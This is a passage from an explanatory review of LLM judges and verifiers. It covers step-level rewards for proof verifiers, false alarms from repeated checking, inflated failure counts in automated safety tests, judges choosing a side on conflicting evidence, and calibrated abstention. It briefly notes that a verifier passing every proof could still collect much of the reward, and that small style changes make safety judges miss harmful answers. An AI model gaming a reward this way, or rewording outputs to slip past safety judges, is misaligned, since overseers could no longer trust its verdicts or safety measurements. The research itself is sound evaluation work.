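Rewarding only the verdict mostly lowered the verifier's threshold. The additional faulty proofs lowered it again but barely changed how well the verifier distinguished correct proofs from faulty ones. The largest gain came from about 1,200 correct proofs, which Kong and colleagues made by having models repair faulty ones using the experts' suggestions. These gave the verifier more examples of correct proofs that resembled faulty ones. The test set had only 94 proofs, so the smaller differences between rows may be due to chance.

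A reward can also require the judge to locate the error. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, trained verifiers to mark each step of a proof as right or wrong, with every step after the first error counted as wrong. The reward is

r = 0.7 × R_step + 0.3 × (1 if the overall verdict is right, otherwise 0)

For a flawed proof, R_step is the share of right steps that the verifier marks right, multiplied by the share of wrong steps that it marks wrong. If the last two of six steps are wrong and the verifier flags only the last, R_step is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the reward is 0.65. If it flags all six steps, R_step is zero and the reward is 0.3. For a sound proof, flagging a single step reduces the reward to zero.

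A verifier that passed every proof would still earn the full reward on the sound ones, which made up about 60% of the collection. The trained verifiers did not pass everything. On a test set where half the proofs were sound, a model with 4 billion parameters labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of proofs, up from 48.2% before training. Claude Opus 5 did so in 80.3%. The 4-billion-parameter model did less well on human-graded competition proofs, where its balanced accuracy was 66.4%, compared with 80.7% to 85.4% for four commercial models.

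The labels also limit what a verifier can learn from such a reward. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues produced theirs automatically by having a model write each step both in ordinary language and in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 steps labelled wrong from each of the two largest classes of mathematical error, and judged 13 of the 30 in each class to be sound. If it was right, the reward sometimes penalised a verifier for accepting sound work.

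### What repeated search does

Checking the same work many times raises the chance of finding a real fault, but also of reporting a false one. If each attempt on a sound item has a false-alarm rate of a, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one false finding in N attempts is

1 − (1 − a)^N

If a judge has a false-alarm rate of 5% and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34% after 8 attempts, 76% after 28 and 96% after 64. Even at a rate of 1%, the chance is 47% after 64 attempts.

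The effect matters most when one flag is enough to reject an item. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) applies this rule to proofs. One version of its method repeatedly splits a proof in half and checks the parts, with up to 15 checks in four rounds. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the same rule and notes that extra runs can add flags but never remove them. More runs therefore reduce misses but increase false alarms.

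Repeated checks by the same model are far from independent. Kong and colleagues' verifier had a false-alarm rate of 18.6% in a single check, so eight independent checks would have rejected 81% of sound proofs. The actual figure was 20.6%, so the verifier mostly objected to the same sound proofs each time. Its misses also repeated, since the eight checks caught 85% of faulty proofs, whereas independent checks would have caught nearly all of them.

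Reviewing the same work again can also make a review worse. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) tested reviews on 30 pieces of work with known errors. A single review in the session that produced the work gave an average of 1.4 real and 4.2 false findings. With a second review in the same session, the averages were 1.1 real and 4.4 false, and precision fell from 26.2% to 21.0%. A review in a fresh session did better than either, with 1.4 real and 3.1 false findings.

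Strict repeated checking makes sense when missing a fault would be serious and a rejected item is easy to replace. For the hardest competition problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 kept revising its proofs until one passed 64 checks or it reached a limit of 16 rounds. If each check independently had a 5% chance of rejecting a sound proof, such a proof would pass all 64 only about 4% of the time, but a model can keep writing new proofs.

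False findings do more harm when they become training labels, so Shao and colleagues checked reported problems before using them as labels. Their system analysed each new proof several times. If an analysis reported a problem, a majority of further checks had to confirm it. A proof received a low score only if enough confirmed analyses supported that score, and full marks if no analysis found a genuine problem. The system discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, it replaced human labelling entirely.

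### Inflated counts in safety tests

Automated safety tests often search repeatedly for a fault. A program sends a chatbot harmful requests, sometimes collecting many answers to each, and a model judge decides which answers are harmful. The usual method counts a request as a safety failure if the judge flags any of the answers, so one false alarm is enough to record a failure.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that one judge had already flagged as harmful. It then tested four other judges on a selection of these answers, half of which people had labelled harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The paper also measured performance across all possible thresholds for one judge and one chatbot. The best result corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.5, so moving that judge's threshold would have helped little.

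These results apply to hard cases, because the selection excluded answers that the first judge had considered safe, such as plain refusals, which the other judges would probably have found easier. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of how judges perform on ordinary conversations, but they are relevant to the flagged answers that safety tests count.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects the counts by multiplying the share of requests counted as failures by the judge's precision. For example, if the judge flags an answer to 90 of 100 requests and has a precision of 30%, the corrected count is 27. In one comparison of test procedures, the procedure with the highest original count, which sampled many answers per request, had the lowest count after correction.

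The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers to a request before counting a failure. If the judge's precision is 30%, one flagged answer gives a 30% chance that the chatbot really produced something harmful. Five flagged answers would give an 83% chance that at least one is harmful if the judge's errors were independent, but the chance is lower if the judge keeps making the same mistake about similar answers.

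The correction removes only false alarms. People labelled only the flagged answers, so the study could not measure how many harmful answers the first judge missed. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) measured both false alarms and misses in four safety judges, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites it as evidence that small changes in writing style can substantially increase misses. A test can therefore also undercount a chatbot's harmful answers.

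## Why judges choose a side when the evidence does not

In the earlier sections, judges mostly chose between two verdicts, one of which was right. Sometimes neither verdict is right, because the evidence is missing, supports both sides or shows no difference between two candidates. Judges often pick a side in such cases even when they could return a neutral verdict. They also decline to answer some questions that the evidence settles.

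### What the neutral verdicts mean

| Verdict | Meaning | What could settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Not enough evidence | The evidence neither supports nor refutes the claim | More evidence |
| Conflicting evidence | Some of the evidence supports the claim and some refutes it | A narrower claim, or a reason to trust one source more |
| Tie | The two candidates are equally good | Nothing, because the tie is the answer |
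| Underdetermined | Each candidate is better on some criteria, and the rubric does not rank the criteria | A rule for weighing the criteria |
| Cannot assess | The judge lacks what it needs to apply a criterion | The missing material |

The difference between missing and conflicting evidence matters most for systems that can search. Xu (2026) points out in *Cherry-pick Override* that better retrieval can supply missing evidence but cannot remove a real conflict, because the judge already has both sides. Searching again helps only if the sources merely seem to conflict, for example because one is out of date.

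Settling an underdetermined comparison requires a decision about values. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to the question "How can I get to campus?" Answer A names two travel options and mentions their cost. Answer B recommends one option and stays within 12 words. If each of A's two strengths has a weight of 0.35 and each of B's has 0.15, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin.

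One can test whether a rubric supports a winner by scoring each criterion +1 where A is better, −1 where B is better and 0 where they are equal, then multiplying each score by its criterion's weight and adding the results. The rubric supports A only if the total is positive for every set of weights it allows, and B only if the total is always negative. In the example, the total can be 0.4 or −0.4, so the rubric supports neither.

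Some judging software discourages neutral verdicts. The default instructions in *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for rubric-based judging, define "cannot assess" as insufficient evidence and tell the judge to use it rarely.

### Conflicting evidence in fact-checking

Xu tested judges on 285 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims with evidence collected by annotators. The dataset labels 150 of them as conflicting, 35 as lacking enough evidence and 100 as supported or refuted. The judges received the evidence directly, so a poor search could not explain their errors.

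The judges often chose a side even though the prompt strongly favoured the "conflicting" verdict. It described four situations that called for that verdict, told judges not to reduce such cases to "refuted", and gave three worked examples that all ended in "conflicting".

| Judge | Chose a side on conflicting claims | Chose a side without enough evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of three older models | 18.7% | 17.1% |
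| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% |

Xu describes the two rates as comparable, although GPT-5.6 Terra's differ considerably. The second group has only 35 claims, so those figures are imprecise. Judges also choose a side when evidence is missing. On a second dataset, which combines Wikipedia sentences from before and after an edit, three of the four single judges did so more often than when evidence conflicted.

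One AVeriTeC claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body. Some of the evidence refuted this for healthy people, but other evidence indicated that prolonged use of N-95 masks could raise carbon dioxide in patients with lung disease. The dataset labels the claim as conflicting, but the panel answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 96%, so the verdict would have passed even a strict confidence threshold.

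The panel had seen both the evidence about healthy people and the evidence of an exception, so the remedy was to report the exception or to judge a narrower claim about healthy people. "Refutes" would have been the natural answer if the panel had seen only the evidence about healthy people, and another search might have helped if it had seen neither part.

The example also shows that the labels are debatable. The exception concerns carbon dioxide, while the claim concerns oxygen, so a careful reader could defend "refutes". Xu began an independent check of the labels but did not finish it. In a trial on 20 claims, one reviewer judged three to be truly conflicting, and the other judged two different claims to be. Xu's rates therefore measure how often judges depart from the dataset's labels, and nobody has confirmed how often choosing a side was a mistake.

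Judges can also report a conflict that is not there, as the panel did on 17 of the 100 one-sided claims. These false alarms matter more in practice than in Xu's sample, because conflicting claims are usually much rarer. AVeriTeC's development set has 500 claims, of which 38 are conflicting and 427 are one-sided. At the measured rates, the panel would wrongly choose a side on about 7 of the 38 and wrongly call about 73 of the 427 conflicting. Only about a quarter of its "conflicting" verdicts would match the labels.

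The panel wrongly chose a side on 28 conflicting claims. Complete votes are available for 27 of these, and in 13 of the 27, two judges outvoted a third that had declined to take a side. If the panel returned "conflicting" whenever any judge did, its error rate on conflicting claims would fall from 18.7% to 10.0%, but its rate of correct verdicts on one-sided claims would also fall, from 78% to 67%.

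### When two candidates are equally good

People call a comparison a tie fairly often. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of systems, and 21.1% where the systems were close in quality.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested judges on pairs that were nearly all ties. One language model wrote two summaries of each document, with the same meaning but different wording. Two people checked 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties. Five small open models then made 1,000 comparisons each with three prompts:

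- The direct prompt asked which summary was better overall and why.
- The criteria prompt told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, then decide.
- The evidence-first prompt made the judge write notes on each criterion, with supporting quotations, before giving a verdict. It then had to score both summaries from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only those notes, and combine the scores.

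None of the five judges declared a tie with the direct prompt. They declared ties in 710 to 840 of the 1,000 comparisons with the criteria prompt, and in 824 to 937 with the evidence-first prompt.

Judges probably recorded no ties with the direct prompt because it did not offer that option. Tapwal and colleagues write that judges could not abstain with this prompt, but the version they print lists "Tie" as an allowed answer. As printed, the direct and criteria prompts offer the same answers and differ mainly in one sentence about the criteria. That sentence alone probably would not have raised the number of ties from none to over 700.

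The evidence-first prompt also made the ties more stable. When labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older method, ties fell to between 76 and 215 per 1,000 with the criteria prompt but stayed between 825 and 925 per 1,000 with the evidence-first prompt.

More ties are an improvement only if the judge can still detect real differences. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested this with pairs of answers that reached the same correct conclusion. One answer gave the full chain of evidence, while the other left out or weakened a necessary step but displayed citations. In 91 of 100 pairs, both human annotators preferred the complete answer.

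Prompts that told judges more firmly to ignore citations stopped them from favoring answers because of the citations, but some also made judges declare ties when one answer was really better. Accuracy stayed at 93% or higher when one answer was plainly wrong, so a test with only obvious errors would have missed this problem. Zhao and colleagues avoided it by having a model remove the citations before the judge compared the answers. The judges then chose the better answer in at least 96.5% of cases.

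Ties can also come from a coarse scoring scale. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs were tied. In 3,662 of these ties, a reference measure rated one response higher. When asked to compare those pairs directly, the judge chose a side 97.9% of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5%. Asking for a direct comparison therefore recovered information that the scores had missed, though the choice was wrong in roughly one pair in five.

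A judge's votes can split evenly because of the order in which it sees the responses, even when it has found no tie. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) collected four votes per pair by using two prompts and showing the responses in both orders. In 905 of a Qwen judge's 929 even splits, the judge had picked the first response shown in all four votes. Explicit ties can also change with the order. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), judges that reflected before answering said "equal" in 63% to 74% of calls. For 9% to 27% of pairs, they said "equal" in one order but picked a winner in the other.

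### Declining to answer when the answer is settled

Missing information does not always prevent a verdict. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) used 16 medical scoring systems to test whether models can tell when it does. The models assessed patients instead of another system's work, but the task resembles applying a rubric with a pass mark.

One of the systems, CHADS₂, estimates the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. It gives 2 points for an earlier stroke and 1 point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older. A total of 2 or more means high risk. A 65-year-old who has had a stroke already has 2 points, so the missing answers about the other conditions cannot change the result. If the record gives only the patient's age, the total could be anywhere from 0 to 5, and the right answer is "unable to determine".

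In general, a case is settled if the lowest possible score reaches the threshold or the highest possible score falls short of it. Watanabe and colleagues tested eight models, each only on the scoring systems it could explain correctly. With complete information, the models were right at least 93% of the time. The table shows the share of correct answers when information was missing, with a plain prompt and with a cautious one.

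| Model | Settled cases | Unsettled cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 85% | 11% → 57% |
| o3-pro | 97% → 97% | 34% → 47% |
| GPT-4o | 82% → 86% | 57% → 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% → 100% | 43% → 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% → 93% | 57% → 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% → 62% | 64% → 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89% → 89% | 32% → 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% → 72% | 62% → 69% |

The cautious prompt warned of extreme consequences, including prison for the person asking, and told the model to answer "unable to determine" if it was unsure. It also asked for step-by-step reasoning, which alone accounted for all of GPT-5.2's improvement on unsettled cases.

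Across all models and prompts, better performance on unsettled cases tended to go with worse performance on settled ones (rank correlation −0.45). Watanabe and colleagues conclude that reducing premature answers inevitably increases unnecessary abstention, which is a stronger claim than their results support. The cautious prompt helped all eight models on unsettled cases, and only Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 got worse on settled ones. Each percentage is based on only 21 to 32 cases, so small changes mean little.

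Of 125 wrong answers with a step-by-step prompt, 102 came from filling in missing values with plausible ones. For example, Gemini 3 Pro assessed a patient with an inflamed pancreas who had no severity points and four missing test results. Three abnormal results among those four would have made the case severe, but the model assumed it was not because the other readings were normal.

Another 18 errors came from treating any missing information as decisive. GPT-5.2 added up 7 points for a newborn on the Apgar scale, where 7 or more is normal. The muscle tone score was missing and could only have added points, yet the model answered "unable to determine". The model needed to compute the lowest and highest possible totals. A general instruction to be more cautious would not fix this mistake.

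### Three possible explanations

Some of the errors occur because judges have no option for conflicting evidence. When Xu's panel could answer only "supports", "refutes" or "not enough evidence", it chose a side on 88.7% of the conflicting claims, compared with 18.7% when "conflicting" was available. But the prompt that offered "conflicting" also included arguments for choosing it. When Xu gave the four single judges only the names of the four verdicts and a short description of each, they chose a side on 59% to 64% of conflicting claims.

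The detailed prompt prevented between 23 and 57 of these errors per judge. Xu says in one passage that it produced more false "conflicting" verdicts on one-sided claims than the plain prompt, and in another that it produced fewer. The signs in Xu's table fit the first account. If that account is correct, the detailed prompt prevented errors partly by making the judges more likely to call evidence conflicting, whether or not it was.

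Pan and colleagues ran a stricter test of whether judges pick a side because they lack another option. They told judges which response was better on each of five criteria, so the judges did not have to read or score the responses. The judges could answer "equal" or "underdetermined" instead of picking a winner, and the rule required "underdetermined" whenever each response was better on at least one criterion. Six models that did not reason before answering judged every clear win and every equal pair correctly, but they picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 underdetermined pairs.

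Reversing the order of the responses changed many of these choices. In all 577 cases where the choice stayed the same, the judge picked the response that was better on more criteria. The judges apparently used majority voting, a familiar rule, although the stated rule explicitly banned it.

Reasoning almost eliminated this error. In a similar test of three models that reasoned first, only 2 of 9,720 judgments broke the rule. Xu switched off or minimised reasoning where possible, so the fact-checking rates may overstate the problem for judges that reason at length. Reasoning helped less when judges had to assess real text themselves. Even with an explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 16 of 45 presentations where human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted, and some open models did so in most cases. In some of these cases, the models may have judged the individual criteria differently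 from the raters.

Training incentives may also lead judges to choose a side. Xu cites an argument by Kalai and colleagues that models learn to guess because common tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty. This would explain why judges underuse both "conflicting" and "not enough evidence", but Xu did not test the idea. This explanation also fits poorly with the needless abstentions in ClinDet-Bench.

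The third possibility is that judges recognise a conflict but do not act on it. In a new conversation that did not mention verdicts, Xu asked each judge whether some of the evidence supported the claim and some refuted it, and required a quotation for each side. GPT-5.6 Terra had chosen a side on 44 claims with conflicting evidence, and it now found both sides in 29 of them. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. On one-sided claims they had judged correctly, the two judges reported both sides only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively.

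The result holds for only two of the four judges. The other two found both sides in just over half of the claims they had called conflicting, so the test was not reliable for them. The question also directs attention to both sides, so a judge that finds both when asked might not have noticed the conflict when it gave its original verdict.

Xu therefore had judges list the evidence for and against each claim, then give a verdict with the list visible. GPT-5.6 Terra still chose a side on 27 conflicting claims, and for 18 of these its list included evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 chose a side on 33, and its list included evidence for the other side on 23 of them. The table shows how listing the evidence changed the two kinds of error.

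| Judge | Chose a side on conflicting claims | Called one-sided claims conflicting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% → 18.0% | 9.0% → 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.2% → 22.1% | 5.1% → 8.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.3% → 38.9% | 4.0% → 4.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.6% → 25.0% | 18.0% → 13.0% |

Listing the evidence clearly improved only gpt-oss-120b's ability to tell claims with conflicting evidence from those without it. The main change in GPT-5.6 Terra was that it answered "conflicting" more often. With the mix of claims in AVeriTeC's development set, listing the evidence would stop Terra from wrongly choosing a side on about 4 claims but would add about 47 false reports of conflict.

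## Letting a judge abstain when its confidence is low

A judge that may abstain can leave doubtful cases to someone else instead of guessing. Abstaining means only that the judge is too unsure to give a verdict. It differs from the neutral verdicts in the previous section, such as "conflicting evidence", which are claims about the evidence and can be wrong. Most methods give each verdict an uncertainty score and keep the verdict only if the score is below a threshold. This works only if wrong verdicts tend to have higher scores than right ones, but many judges are very confident when they are wrong.

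### Chow's rule

The idea of abstaining comes from work on machines that read printed characters. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out when such a machine should refuse to name a character. He assigned a penalty to each kind of error and to each refusal, and derived the system with the lowest expected penalty. Agrawala's collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints the paper.

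*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two possible verdicts. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error, 0 for a correct verdict and c for abstaining. If the probability of a fault is p, the average penalty is 1 − p for flagging and p for passing. The judge should therefore flag when p is above 1 − c, pass when p is below c, and abstain in between. With c = 0.2, it gives a verdict only when it is more than 80% sure.

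One error can also be worse than the other. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 4, a miss has a loss of 20, and a human check has a loss of 1 and always gives the right answer. If p is the probability of a fault, flagging has a lower expected loss than a check when 4(1 − p) is less than 1, so when p is above 75%. Passing has a lower expected loss than a check when 20p is less than 1, so when p is below 5%. The judge should abstain when p is between 5% and 75%.

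Chow assumed that the machine knows the true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites evidence that Chow's rule does badly when the estimated probabilities are far from the true ones. Newer methods therefore use labelled examples to find a threshold that works for a particular judge.

### Coverage and selective risk

For a judge that may abstain, coverage is the share of items on which it gives a verdict, and selective risk is the error rate among those verdicts. The table shows results for a hypothetical judge that assesses 1,000 items.

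| Gives a verdict if uncertainty is at most | Verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 12 | 40% | 3% |
| 0.3 | 700 | 49 | 70% | 7% |
| 1.0 (never abstains) | 1,000 | 150 | 100% | 15% |

The added verdicts have higher error rates than the averages. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.3 adds 300 verdicts, of which 37 are wrong (12%). Removing the threshold adds another 300, of which 101 are wrong (34%).

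Selective risk counts false alarms and misses together, so it can be low even when the miss rate is high. If only 20 of the 400 items in the first row were faulty and the judge passed 12 of those 20, its selective risk would be 3% even though it missed 60% of the faulty items it judged.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, developed a way to keep selective risk below a chosen limit. Their judges decide whether an answer to a factual question is correct, without a reference answer, and reply "True" or "False" with a brief explanation. The uncertainty score is the entropy of the verdict:

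U = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the word "True". U is 0.69 when p is 50%, 0.50 when p is 80% and 0.06 when p is 99%.

To choose a threshold, they ran the judge on a calibration set of 1,000 answers already labelled right or wrong. For each possible threshold, they counted how many verdicts the judge would give and how many would be wrong. A low error rate could be luck, so they calculated a 95% confidence upper limit on the true rate, called the Clopper–Pearson bound. With 5 errors in 100 verdicts, the observed rate is 5% but the bound is 10.2%. With 50 errors in 1,000, the bound falls to 6.3%. Even a judge with no errors needs 59 verdicts to bring the bound below 5%.

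When the judge's uncertainty is above the threshold, the system searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again. It accepts the new verdict if the uncertainty is now below a second threshold and abstains if not. Badshah and colleagues chose the pair of thresholds that gave the most verdicts while keeping the bound within the chosen limit.

For any pair of thresholds fixed in advance, the bound has at least a 95% probability of being equal to or higher than the true selective risk. The proof assumes that the calibration items and later items come independently from the same source, and that the judge and the search engine always return the same output for the same input.

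But Badshah and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds instead of fixing one in advance, so the best pair may have looked good by chance. A strict correction divides the 5% chance of failure by the number of pairs tried. They consider this too cautious and use the uncorrected thresholds for their main results. The table shows Qwen3-8B judging its own answers with and without this correction, with selective risk limited to 20%.

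| Questions | Coverage without search | Coverage with search | With search and correction | Selective risk with search, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% | 16% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 5% | 18% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% | 12% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% | 18% |

The judge never had to abstain on TriviaQA or PopQA, because with search results its error rate was already below 20%. Stricter limits reduced coverage much more. At a limit of 10%, uncorrected coverage was 63% on TriviaQA and 87% on PopQA, but only 2% on Natural Questions and 4% on HotpotQA. At 5%, it was 12% on TriviaQA and zero on the other three. At that limit, none of the four judges tested exceeded 21% coverage on any dataset.

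Selective risk, averaged over 100 random splits of the data, stayed within the limit for every judge and dataset. These averages do not show how often a single split exceeded the limit, but the results varied by only one or two percentage points between splits, so large overshoots were probably rare.

On HotpotQA, much of the extra coverage that Badshah and colleagues credit to the search results came from the second prompt and its separate threshold. In their control, which used that prompt with no search results in it, coverage was 57%, compared with 5% for the ordinary prompt and 74% with real results. A different second prompt, which asked the judge to check its own verdict, raised coverage only to 7%.

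### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) pass uncertain cases to a stronger judge instead of giving the same judge more evidence. Each judge compares two responses, with the goal of matching human preferences. Mistral-7B judges first, and cases where its confidence is too low go to GPT-3.5 and then, if necessary, to GPT-4-turbo. If GPT-4-turbo's confidence is also too low, the system abstains. These models are now old, but the method does not depend on them.

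Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment 1,000 times with different calibration and test data and counted how often the verdicts reached the target. The table shows the results for Chatbot Arena conversations, with a target of 85% agreement and a permitted failure rate of 10%.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo without abstention | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, verdict if confidence is at least 85% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
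| GPT-4-turbo, threshold from the observed error rate | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three judges, thresholds from an upper bound | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Treating GPT-4-turbo's confidence as accurate almost always failed. Choosing a threshold from the observed error rate worked in only about half the runs, which shows why the upper bound is needed.

GPT-4-turbo made only 17.5% of the judgments in the three-judge system. But the system prompts each judge five times, so it costs 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every item. A version that prompts each judge once costs about a third less than GPT-4-turbo alone and covers 60.9% of the items. Neither cost includes having people assess the remaining cases.

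### Where the confidence comes from

A judge's confidence can be measured by a number it states, by the probabilities it gives to the possible verdict words, or by how often it repeats the same verdict. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares all three for 14 judges on JudgeBench, a test of 350 response pairs, each with one correct and one subtly wrong response.

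Calibration error is the average gap between a judge's confidence and its accuracy across groups of verdicts with similar confidence. GPT-4o's error was 39 percentage points for stated confidence, 45 for token probabilities and 47 for agreement over ten runs. Repeating the question therefore did not reduce the error, probably because the judge often made the same mistake each time. The best judges had errors of about 12 points for stated confidence.

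These figures may exaggerate the overconfidence of the weakest judges. Mistral-Nemo was right on 20% of pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the scoring may have counted ties or inconsistent answers as errors.

Jung and colleagues obtained better confidence estimates by prompting the judge five times, each time with examples of a different annotator's preferences, and averaging the probabilities. On one set of chatbot responses, this cut GPT-4-turbo's calibration error from about 22 points to 10. The averaged probability was also better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.72, compared with 0.64 for token probabilities and 0.55 for stated confidence.

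Stated confidence was also poor in a larger comparison. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) asked 13 judges for the probability that an answer was correct, on eight kinds of task. They measured the judges' Brier scores, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. The eight small models in the main experiment averaged 0.41, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.23.

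*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and were underconfident on easy ones. Both studies tested models on answering questions, not on judging. If judges behave the same way, a confidence threshold chosen on easy work will let through too many errors on hard work.

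A simple formula can correct a judge's confidence. Temperature scaling fits one number, which moves all the judge's probabilities towards or away from 50%, while Platt scaling fits two. Afrin and Shihab tested whether a correction fitted on one task worked on another. Platt scaling made the probabilities worse in 34% of these transfers, and temperature scaling in 13%. When they fitted the corrections to just 16 labelled examples from the new task, the figures fell to 12% and 9%.

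Such corrections normally keep verdicts in the same order of confidence, so they cannot improve the trade-off between coverage and selective risk, but they can move verdicts across a fixed threshold. In one test, Platt scaling fitted on other tasks cut coverage from 74% to 37% and increased the total penalty for errors and abstentions.

Improving the trade-off requires a score that ranks verdicts better. Badshah and colleagues added a component to their judge and trained it to predict whether the judge's verdicts were right. At a 10% limit, coverage on HotpotQA rose from 4% to 44%. At a 5% limit, coverage rose from zero to 71% on PopQA but fell from 12% to zero on TriviaQA.

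### High confidence when no option is right

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested models' confidence in choosing legal holdings, meaning what courts decided in particular cases. The models read a passage from a US court opinion that cited a case, then chose that case's holding from five options or answered that none applied. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir had replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so "none" was the right answer. A judge that checks citations faces a similar decision, although the models in this test selected answers rather than grading another model's work.

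In a pilot with 1,000 items, GPT-6 Luna stated its confidence along with its answers. It chose a holding in 60% of the items that had no correct holding, and its mean stated confidence in those choices was 0.91. Making it abstain when its confidence was below 0.90 reduced the number of wrong choices, but Demir points out that finding such a threshold requires labelled data.

The main study compared ordinary language models with decision models (the last two rows of the table), which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. It did not ask the models to state their confidence.

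| Model | Chose a holding when none was right | Answered "none" when one was right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| Jev | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| pplx-decider | 56.5% | 1.8% |

Jev made the fewest wrong choices when no option was right, but it also rejected about a quarter of the sets that contained the correct holding. The ordinary models used their lowest reasoning settings, so they might do better with more reasoning.

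Demir then accepted Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider gave the same one, and sent the rest to a person. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all items, while unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. On these figures, the second check is worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review. But the count of unnecessary reviews leaves out items with no correct holding, which also take up a reviewer's time, so the true threshold is probably higher.

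### What a guarantee does not cover

A confidence threshold chosen on one task may fail on another. Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee correct confidence on a new task without labels from that task or assumptions about how it differs from the old one. Suppose a judge's answers look the same on two new tasks, but it is right 25% of the time on one and 75% on the other. Its confidence will then be the same on both, so it must be off by at least 25 points on one of them.

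An item can get a low uncertainty score even if it is unlike the calibration data. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish abstaining on ambiguous cases from abstaining on cases unlike anything in the training data. Detecting unfamiliar cases usually requires comparing them with earlier examples.

The guarantees have held under some moderate changes. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches about three months later on two datasets. Many of the results had changed, but selective risk stayed within the limits. Jung and colleagues calibrated their system on some chatbots and tested it on others, and it reached its targets in more than 90% of runs. Even so, Badshah and colleagues advise recalibrating whenever the task, the judge or the model being judged changes.

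The guarantee limits disagreement with the calibration labels, which may be wrong. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, a small language model produced the labels by comparing answers with references. If 5% of the labels on accepted items were wrong, the true selective risk could be as high as 23% when the measured risk is 18%.

The labelling method also affects coverage. With Qwen3-14B as the judge and a 15% limit, coverage on Natural Questions was 56% with the model's labels. It fell to zero when an answer had to match the reference word for word, probably because many correct answers used different words.

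**Confident errors.** If the first judge is confident enough in a wrong verdict, the system accepts it without searching or consulting a stronger judge. In one of Badshah and colleagues' examples, the judge accepted the claim that Steve Carell voiced a character in *SpongeBob SquarePants*, and called it "a well-documented fact". Search results showed that Johnny Depp voiced the character. The system would not have searched if the judge's first uncertainty score had been below the threshold. A threshold can also miss confident verdicts on conflicting evidence.

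The guarantee allows some of these errors, since a 20% limit permits one wrong verdict in five. If confident errors are too common, calibration finds no acceptable threshold and the judge abstains on every case.

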